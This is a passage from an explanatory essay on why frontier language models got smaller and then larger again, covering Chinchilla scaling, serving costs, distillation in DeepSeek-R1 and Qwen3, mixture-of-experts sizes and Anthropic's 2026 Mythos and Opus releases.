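Erdil gave four reasons for the reversal, and the oldest was a correction to the scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should make each about 3.2 times larger. They attributed the earlier advice partly to a flaw in the experiments. Training makes smaller adjustments to a model as a run goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues had timed this decrease for a long run even when they measured a short one. This made short runs look less effective than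 they could be, which distorted the trend.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Since training compute is about $6ND$, a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and DeepMind's own Gopher on about one.

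DeepMind tested the formula by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as Gopher but beat it on most tasks, scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up in two later checks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the constants DeepMind published for the formula imply about 70 tokens per parameter. They recovered the data from one of DeepMind's graphs, fitted the formula again and got about 20. The discrepancy arose because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that DeepMind's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio stays near 20 with any of the possible counts.

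By this rule, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times too large because the best formula available in 2020 was wrong. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the new rule cut the compute needed by a factor ranging from 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 for models the size of PaLM.

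Some of the shrinkage after GPT-3 therefore came from correcting a mistake, which developers could do without learning anything about models' abilities. Chinchilla is also good evidence against Karpathy's claim that good small models need the help of larger ones. DeepMind built it with a better formula, without using Gopher to rewrite the training text or teach the smaller model. But the formula accounts for only a fourfold reduction in size, and Karpathy had a much larger one in mind.

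The Chinchilla law can't explain why models became smaller than GPT-4 while training budgets were rising, because the optimal model size under that law grows with the budget. A hundred times the compute means ten times the parameters. OpenAI hasn't said which scaling rule it followed for GPT-4, which came out a year after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper.

### What users do to the calculation

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. Erdil argued that this omission became expensive once ChatGPT and GPT-4 had attracted far more users than the companies had planned for.

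Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, restated the problem with users included. The developer fixes the loss it wants and looks for the model that minimises

$$6ND_{\text{train}} + 2ND_{\text{serve}},$$

where $D_{\text{serve}}$ is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. Extra training text is a one-off cost, but the company pays for every extra parameter each time anyone uses the model. For a model as good as a Chinchilla-style one with 30 billion parameters, and with 10 trillion tokens to serve, they found it cheapest to train 13.6 billion parameters on 2.84 times as much text. This reduces the total compute by 28%.

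The effect is larger at the scale of the leading models. Suppose a company can train either of the two models below and expects to serve 100 trillion tokens. The sizes are hypothetical, and the losses come from the formula as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it.

| | 400 billion parameters, 8 trillion tokens | 100 billion parameters, 32 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 320 |
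| Training compute (FLOP) | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Serving 100 trillion tokens (FLOP) | $8.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Total (FLOP) | $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Predicted loss | 1.901 | 1.913 |

The smaller model saves 60% of the total and is slightly worse. The company could have reached the same loss, 1.913, by training a well-proportioned model with about half the training compute. With DeepMind's original constants, there is almost no difference between the two models. The true gap may be wider than either set of constants suggests, because Sardana and colleagues trained 47 small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that the loss kept falling, but more slowly than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios would predict.

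A company can also reduce its total cost without giving up any quality. By the same formula, a 200-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 trillion tokens would match the 400-billion-parameter model exactly. Training it costs about a third more, but the company recovers the difference after serving 17 trillion tokens. By 100 trillion, the combined cost of training and serving is a third lower than for the larger model.

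Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, so training compute rose by a factor of 7.5 while the size stayed the same. Though the leading models of 2024 had fewer parameters, this doesn't mean companies spent less on training them. Epoch AI estimates that in February 2025, Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, became the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, about five times as many as either model in the table.

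Erdil's other two reasons also concern the cost of producing tokens. One is that reasoning models write out long chains of working, perhaps ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees, which makes a cheap, fast model more valuable. This may well have influenced later models, but it explains GPT-4o only if OpenAI was planning ahead, since its first reasoning model, o1, came out four months later. The other is that a developer generating synthetic training data can use more compute to improve each token instead of making the model bigger. Erdil also suspected that both companies had distilled their smaller models from larger ones, which neither has confirmed.

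### Whether developers had learned what they needed

A company can have any of these reasons without knowing which abilities it wants. Sardana and colleagues measure "quality" by a single number, the loss, and their smaller model is still trained to predict the next token in general text. The companies' own statements about size also had little to do with abilities. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to chip makers' old race for higher clock speeds, which had reached a dead end, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Meta cited the lower cost of serving small models as a motive for its first Llama models.

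GPT-4o seems to have kept nearly all of GPT-4's recall of obscure facts, judging by the three-point difference that Li measured. It also handled speech and images. A company that had worked out which abilities mattered could have dropped some of the others, and recall of obscure facts would have been an obvious one to drop. GPT-4o therefore looks much more like a cheaper general model than one built around a known need.

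OpenAI may still have learned something from GPT-4 that made GPT-4o possible. A calculation that accounts for users requires the developer to estimate, before training, what quality the model should reach and how many tokens people will want from it. In 2022 these estimates were guesses. By 2024, OpenAI knew that a great many people would use a model about as good as GPT-4, and roughly how much they would use it. This could be called exploration, since only a large and expensive model could have provided the information, but OpenAI discovered a market for a general level of quality, which it could have done without understanding any of the abilities involved. On the public evidence, the arrival of users explains GPT-4o better than a new understanding of what the model needed to do.

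### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

Companies could also make smaller models because reaching a given level of performance keeps taking less compute. This trend began well before language models. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that by 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. As with GPT-3, part of the gain came from waste in the original training. If AlexNet's creators had stopped training once further passes through the data no longer helped much, the improvement would have been 30 times.

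The most dramatic figure for language models comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which found that the highest capability density across 29 open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. A model's capability density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores, divided by the number the model actually has. If this trend continued for a year, a developer could match a 70-billion-parameter model with fewer than 6 billion parameters. The main weakness of the measure is that it depends entirely on popular benchmarks, and scores can rise because developers train with those benchmarks in mind. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's capability in absolute terms.

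Li found that the densing law does not hold at all for stored facts. If it did, models of a given size would have gained about 15 points a year on Li's questions. Across 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, the gain was under 2 points a year and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li says this falsifies the law, but the result doesn't contradict the original claim, which was about benchmark scores. It suggests that developers have learned to fit more reasoning, but not more facts, into a small model. Karpathy expected small models to have this weakness, although the result doesn't show that large models had rewritten the small models' training text.

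Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It also reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leaders. Prices also depend on chips and profit margins, so the drop overstates how much the models improved.

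Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, investigated why training now takes less compute. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they give a reduction of about 44-fold over six years, by coincidence the same figure as for AlexNet over seven. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers were filtering the whole web with programs trained to recognise pages that improve a model.

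Patel and Han's largest runs used only $10^{19}$ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and they doubt that better text and better designs would contribute in the same proportions for a leading model. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits more from carefully selected text. They also think the main value of better designs was making very large runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't detect. Still, most of the saving they measured came from choosing better text, which a developer can do by testing different collections on small models, without first discovering a new ability in a large one.

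### Growth since 2025

Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last, because the switch to the Chinchilla law could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump as suddenly again. Better chips would also make larger models affordable to run. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

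The first forecast was probably right, although the companies' secrecy makes it impossible to be sure. Li estimates that Grok-3 and GPT-5 each have about 2 trillion parameters and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has about 3 trillion, all with the same threefold margin of error. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 850 billion, which is less than the usual figure for GPT-4 but more than Li's own estimate for it. The second forecast runs until 2028. Li estimates 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, so models have grown, but by far less than tenfold.

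Open models provide better evidence because their makers publish both total and active parameters. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated) lists the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) covers Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Kimi K3's total parameter count comes from Moonshot AI's launch page, *Kimi K3* (2026), and its active count from the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). The last row includes a Korean model for comparison, with figures from its makers' report, *Motif 3* (2026).

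| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 4.2% |

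Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses only about a quarter as many for each token, so whether the largest open models have grown since 2024 depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. Li found that a model's capacity for facts depends more on the total number than on the active number. A developer can therefore increase that capacity by adding parameters that are idle most of the time, without adding much computation per token.

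The share of parameters active for each token fell from DeepSeek-V2 to Kimi K2 but rose slightly from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's launch page can give the opposite impression because it emphasises that Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or "experts", for each token. That is 1.8% of the experts, down from 2.1% in Kimi K2, but other parts of the model run for every token. The number of active parameters more than tripled from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, so Moonshot AI was willing to use considerably more computation per token.

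The launch page describes Kimi K3 as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier" and notes that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. It says the model is meant for long coding projects, knowledge work and reasoning, but does not name any particular ability that required 2.8 trillion parameters.

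## DeepSeek-R1 and what distillation can pass to smaller models

OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed that they distilled their smaller models of 2024 from larger ones, but DeepSeek has been much more open about its distillation. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 and the smaller models, and what happened when it tried to teach a small model the same skill without R1's output.

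### Reinforcement learning on a very large base model

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general base model with 671 billion parameters in total. It gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Each answer earned a reward $r_i$ for being correct and for keeping to a simple format, and the procedure compared that reward with those of the rest of the group:

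$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, then $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens of right answers more probable and the tokens of wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek left out human-written worked examples at this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could find.

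Over 10,400 steps of this training, the average score on AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point it suddenly started writing "wait" far more often. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek added some written examples and more reinforcement learning to produce R1, which scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's o1.

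DeepSeek clearly had a capability target. It wanted better reasoning and measured its progress during development mainly by AIME scores. OpenAI's o1 had shown four months earlier that a model could do well on AIME. DeepSeek published no forecast of the score, and it left the method of reasoning open. The target also influenced model size. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, got no meaningful improvement on AIME, and moved up to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion. This is better evidence for scaling toward a known target than anything OpenAI published about GPT-3 or GPT-4, although DeepSeek was choosing among general models that already existed.

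The formula may partly explain why small models struggled. If all 16 answers in a group are equally wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If every problem were equally hard, a model that is right 15.6% of the time would get at least one correct answer in 93% of its groups, while a model that is right 1% of the time would do so in only 15%. DeepSeek gave a different explanation, which was that the small models' answers became repetitive instead of more accurate as they got longer.

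Small size was not an absolute barrier either. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. They chose it because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned long reasoning from o1's answers on the web. This was a concern with DeepSeek-V3, whose training text included many pages of answers written by OpenAI's models.

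### The six students

DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 samples and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table also includes a model that started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model as one of these but was then trained only with reinforcement learning. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

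| Model | Total parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama, distilled | 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
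| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, distilled | 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | not published | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

At 32 billion parameters, distillation beat direct reinforcement learning by more than 25 points on AIME, even though DeepSeek had run the reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. The gap on science questions was only 7 points. Guo and colleagues also say that the smallest distilled model outperforms the best closed models, but this is true only in mathematics and only against models that don't reason at length before answering. It was far behind GPT-4o on science and programming.

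The comparison at 32 billion parameters has two weaknesses as evidence that a small model needs a large teacher. It leaves out the cost of building R1, and 47% is far below what direct training can achieve at that size. Four months later, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (An Yang and colleagues, 2025) described Qwen3-32B, which scored 81.4% on AIME 2024, slightly more than R1. Its developers trained it mainly by reinforcement learning after showing it some examples of long reasoning, and the model that wrote those examples, QwQ-32B, was no larger. Qwen3-32B had a newer base model than the one DeepSeek used, so the improvement may not have come from better reinforcement learning. But a model with a twentieth of R1's parameters can evidently match its mathematical ability, and a developer could train such a model without a giant teacher for the reasoning stage.

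### What the student learns from

Ordinary training compares a model's probabilities with the one token that actually came next. Distillation in its original form compares them with the teacher's probabilities. For each position in the text, the procedure works as follows:

1. The teacher reads the text so far and gives a probability $p_T(a)$ to every token $a$ that could come next.
2. The student reads the same text and gives its own probabilities, $q_S(a)$.
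3. The procedure computes the loss $-\sum_a p_T(a)\,\ln q_S(a)$, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.
4. It adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this loss and leaves the teacher's alone.

Take the opening "I really like" again, and suppose that only three words could follow. A model first computes a score for each word and then converts the scores into probabilities. Under either kind of training, the push on a word's score is the target probability minus the student's current probability. With invented numbers, and a training text that happens to continue with "chocolate", the pushes in percentage points are:

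| Next word | Student's probability | Push from the text | Teacher's probability | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 40% | +60 | 50% | +10 |
| music | 30% | −30 | 30% | 0 |
| dogs | 30% | −30 | 20% | −10 |

Training on the text pushes the student strongly towards "chocolate" and away from "music", even though its probability for "music" was already sensible. Another text would push it just as strongly towards "music", and these errors average out only over many examples. The teacher has already been trained on many examples, so its probabilities are a much less noisy target.

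This explanation of why distillation helps is plausible, but researchers have not agreed on one. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) list several competing explanations in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large study from Apple. They also tested two common refinements. One is to divide both models' scores by a "temperature" before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution and makes unlikely words count for more. The other is to mix in some of the ordinary loss. Students did best with no flattening, and learning purely from the teacher worked about as well as the best mixture.

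DeepSeek used the simpler method of training on the teacher's written answers, which works even when the two models tokenize text differently. The student learns to predict each token of R1's solution, so a solution of several thousand tokens provides several thousand targets. With reinforcement learning, the student gets one reward per solution and must first find a correct solution on its own.

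Qwen3's developers combined the two methods for their six smaller models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. Each student model first trained on answers written by larger teacher models. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities at every token towards those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The second phase probably helps because the student gets corrections on the kind of text it writes, including its own mistakes.

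Yang and colleagues compared this second phase with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour). Distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many, not counting those used to train the teachers.

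They also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve at all. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and didn't change with reinforcement learning. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gain was one problem, as it was on AIME 2025.

The basic advantage of distillation has held up since. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits the same approach for its small models that handle images. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a September experiment in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher went from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 in 150 updates. With reinforcement learning alone, the student reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. The teacher had already gone through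 105 steps of reinforcement learning on the task, so trial and error was still needed once, to train the teacher.

### Why not start with the small model?

If a skill fits in a small model, a developer could train the small model from the start. Chinchilla and Qwen3-32B show that this sometimes works. It may be slower or more expensive than distillation, because a teacher model provides a richer training signal and because large networks seem to be easier to train.

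Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, studied this with RoBERTa, a language model for analysing text, in versions with 3 to 24 layers. The larger versions took longer per training step but needed so many fewer steps that they reached a given level of performance sooner. The group then trained models of different sizes for the same amount of time, taught them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and shrank them in two ways. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 32. Pruning sets the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero, so they need not be stored.

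For almost any amount of memory, a large model that Li and colleagues had compressed heavily was more accurate than a small one compressed lightly. They also compressed versions from different points in training, and the stopping point made hardly any difference, which suggests that the large models did not compress well only because their training had stopped early. The advantage of size eventually ran out. In a separate translation test, the largest model learned less per hour than the second largest.

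The lottery ticket hypothesis offers a possible explanation. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who proposed it in 2018, trained image-recognition networks, pruned most of the parameters and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. When they retrained the smaller network, it often matched the original with 10 to 20% of the parameters or fewer. With new random starting values, the same small network did worse. On this view, a large network is like a large batch of lottery tickets. It is likely to contain a small network with lucky starting values, but nobody can tell which one until the large network has been trained. That would be a good reason to train a large network even when a small one could perform the skill.

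Both pieces of evidence come from networks that are tiny by current standards, and Frankle and Carbin's procedure needed changes before it worked on bigger ones. The evidence also explains pruning much better than distillation. DeepSeek's students were separate models with their own pretraining, not pieces of R1, and they inherited no lucky starting values from it.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

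Busbridge and colleagues give the most direct answer to the objection, at least for pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the student's loss. With enough text or computation, ordinary training always matched distillation. A small model can therefore learn to predict text as well without a teacher as with one. The teacher only reduces the computation needed, and whether it does so overall depends on whether the computation used for the teacher is counted.

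With the usual approximations, the full cost of distilling one student is

$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,$$

where $N_S$ and $N_T$ are the parameters of the student and the teacher, and $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the tokens each trains on. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher over the student's text, and the third is the teacher's training.

Suppose a company wants an 8-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion tokens, and must first train a 32-billion-parameter teacher on 640 billion. Training the student takes $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, but the total including the teacher is about $2.35 \times 10^{23}$. With the same compute, the company could have trained the student directly on nearly five times as much text. If it instead distils six such students on the same text and saves the teacher's probabilities for reuse, the total per student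 falls to about $7.9 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

When Busbridge and colleagues included the computation used to train the teacher, the best distilled student was always worse than a student of the same size trained directly with the same total computation. So a company that wants one small model and has no teacher would do better to train that model directly. Distillation works better if the teacher already exists, or if the company will use it for several students or sell access to it, but only up to some amount of training, which is greater for larger students.

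These results are about loss in pretraining, so they don't transfer exactly to R1, whose teacher had also learned through trial and error after pretraining. But the costs are shared in a similar way. DeepSeek and Qwen each spread the cost of their teachers over six students and also released the teachers as models. This makes the exploration-and-compression account more plausible economically, because a company that builds a large model to see what it can do can then use it as a teacher without paying to build another. The same is true of a company that builds one for its customers or to win a mathematics competition.

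A larger teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher affects the student only through the teacher's loss, whatever the teacher's size, and that lowering this loss eventually makes the student worse. They attribute this "capacity gap" to students finding it harder to imitate a teacher as it gets further ahead of them. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports the same pattern in pretraining runs of 300 billion tokens, where a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a student with better benchmark results than a teacher with 8 billion did. It also reports that teachers weaker than the student could help.

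### Llama 4 Behemoth

The largest model that a company has publicly presented as a teacher is Llama 4 Behemoth. Meta previewed it in April 2025, when it released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. According to *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (Willison, 2025), Behemoth had about 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and Meta used it to train both smaller models. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, with 17 billion active in each. A forum post, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, put Behemoth's training compute at about $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, 30% more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. R&D World reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "I'm not aware of anyone training a larger model out there".

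Meta thus planned the compression before it had finished the large model. As with Hinton and colleagues' networks, the large model was meant to help produce smaller ones, and it didn't need to have a new ability to do that. Unless Meta reused Behemoth's predictions, generating them would take more than five times as much compute as training the student. By the approximations above, running Behemoth over one token takes about 576 billion operations, while training a student with 17 billion active parameters on that token takes about 102 billion.

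Nine months later, Meta still had not released the teacher model, Behemoth. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes from January, lists Scout and Maverick as released and Behemoth as previewed. Meta had said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several benchmarks, but outsiders could not test this without access to the model.

The students were not especially strong either. In tests by Qwen's developers, the base version of Qwen3-32B beat Scout's on all 15 benchmarks, with less than a third of the total parameters, though almost twice as many active ones. This shows that a 2-trillion-parameter teacher doesn't guarantee a good small model, but it can't show that Behemoth was too far ahead of its students, because a rival ran the comparison and the two models differ in many ways besides their teachers.

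### What compresses badly

The Qwen3 family shows roughly what is lost as models get smaller. The first model in the table is one of the teachers, and the others are its students. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

| Total parameters | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 98.0% | 85.7% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
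| 14 billion | 96.8% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 97.4% | 76.0% | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| 4 billion | 97.0% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 93.4% | 48.3% | 40.1% | 33.2% |
| 0.6 billion | 77.6% | 10.7% | 27.9% | 12.3% |

On MATH-500, a model with 4 billion parameters scores almost as high as one with 235 billion. On AIME it scores 12 points lower, and the next smaller model scores another 25 points below that. The science scores fall more steadily as the models get smaller, and end up close to the 25% expected from guessing. A company that tested only on MATH-500 would conclude that its small model had kept almost all of the large model's mathematical reasoning, even though the small model does worse on harder problems.

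Recall of obscure facts is the hardest ability to compress into a smaller model. Bojie Li tested models on such facts and found no improvement over time among models of a given size. Li's theoretical explanation is that a model's size limits how much it can memorise. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Even if a model can work out that a museum opened within the last 500 years, picking the right year takes about 9 more bits, which reasoning cannot supply. Li cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

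Skills such as reasoning differ from factual knowledge because a better method can replace many memorised cases. A teacher model can pass on a method in a modest number of worked examples, but it can't increase the student model's capacity to store facts. A company may not mind this limit if its model can look facts up.

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026), Cheng, Wu and colleagues found that compressed models did not lose abilities in a fixed order, such as facts first and mathematics last. They studied twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and either pruned 30% of each model's parameters or stored the parameters in 4 bits. They then measured how much probability the model gave to correct answers in mathematics, programming and question answering. The ability that suffered most varied from one family of models to another, and the size of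 the damage varied by a factor of about a hundred.

In a more controlled set of models, pruning reduced performance in mathematics and programming along a similar curve. Question answering followed no common curve and sometimes improved. This doesn't contradict Bojie Li, because Cheng and colleagues used questions that require combining several pieces of information, not just recalling one obscure fact, and they slightly damaged finished models instead of comparing models of very different sizes.

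Distillation produced uneven results too. Cheng and colleagues trained three small students on about 200,000 tokens of teacher-written text. When this text was a small collection repeated about twelve times, all three students got worse at question answering, and the largest declined the most. When the same total included nine times as much distinct text, all three improved on the original test but still did worse on two other question-answering tests than before distillation. A developer therefore has to know which abilities it wants to keep and check each one. This fits the second half of the exploration-and-compression account fairly well, because a developer that doesn't yet know what it needs can't easily decide how far to shrink a model.

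### Small models as explorers

A May 2026 result complicates the first half of that account, which assumes that exploring takes a large model. DeepSeek's failures with small models had seemed to support that assumption. In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) counted how many AIME problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter base model beat the 4-billion one with a single attempt, but the 4-billion model was ahead with 32 or more attempts, and with about 200 it also overtook the 14-billion model.

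This can happen if the larger model is more reliable but less varied. Suppose one model always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four, while another has a 10% chance of solving each of the ten. The first model scores 60% with either one attempt or 32 per problem, while the second goes from 10% to about 97%. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce solutions that a model produces, so the second model's attempts may be more useful as training material.

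Xu and colleagues therefore had a fixed 1.7-billion-parameter model write most of the early attempts for an 8-billion-parameter learner, which gradually took over writing them. They report a gain of 8.8% on AIME 2024 over ordinary reinforcement learning, with less computation spent on generating attempts. They think distillation makes a small model a consistent variation on its teacher, which leads it to try different kinds of whole solutions instead of making random changes word by word. If so, the small model's usefulness still depends on a larger one. But the comparison of many attempts used base models, and Qwen's developers describe distillation only as a later stage of training, so the variety may come from the model's small size alone.

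Exploration here means finding solutions to problems that people have already set and can check. A small model can evidently help with that. It is much less clear that a small model could have revealed an ability that small models don't have, as GPT-3 did with three-digit addition. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the larger model still ended up with the better scores.

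## Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 5.5: a larger model matched by a cheaper one

Unlike DeepSeek, Anthropic did not publish the sizes of its 2026 models or say whether it used one to train the others, but it released them in almost exactly the order the exploration-and-compression account predicts. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company would not sell it to the public. By late September it was selling Claude Opus 5.5 at less than a sixth of Mythos Preview's price per token. Opus 5.5 did at least as well on Anthropic's security tests as an improved version of Mythos.

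### The releases of 2026

Opus was Anthropic's top tier until April 7, when Mythos Preview started a new one above it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to the model.

Five of its researchers later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that the model's ability to develop working attacks on software weaknesses, known as exploits, was a "step-change" over earlier models. This was one of the main reasons for the limited release. The researchers were less worried by the model's skill at finding weaknesses than by its ability to complete an attack.

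Anthropic released a model of this class to the public on June 9, two months after the announcement. Nolan (2026) recalled in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Anthropic (2026) offered the June model, a successor to Mythos Preview, in two configurations. Fable 5 has safeguards that block or limit its help in areas such as security and biology. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic has kept this pairing, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share one underlying model.

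| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| September 22 | Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

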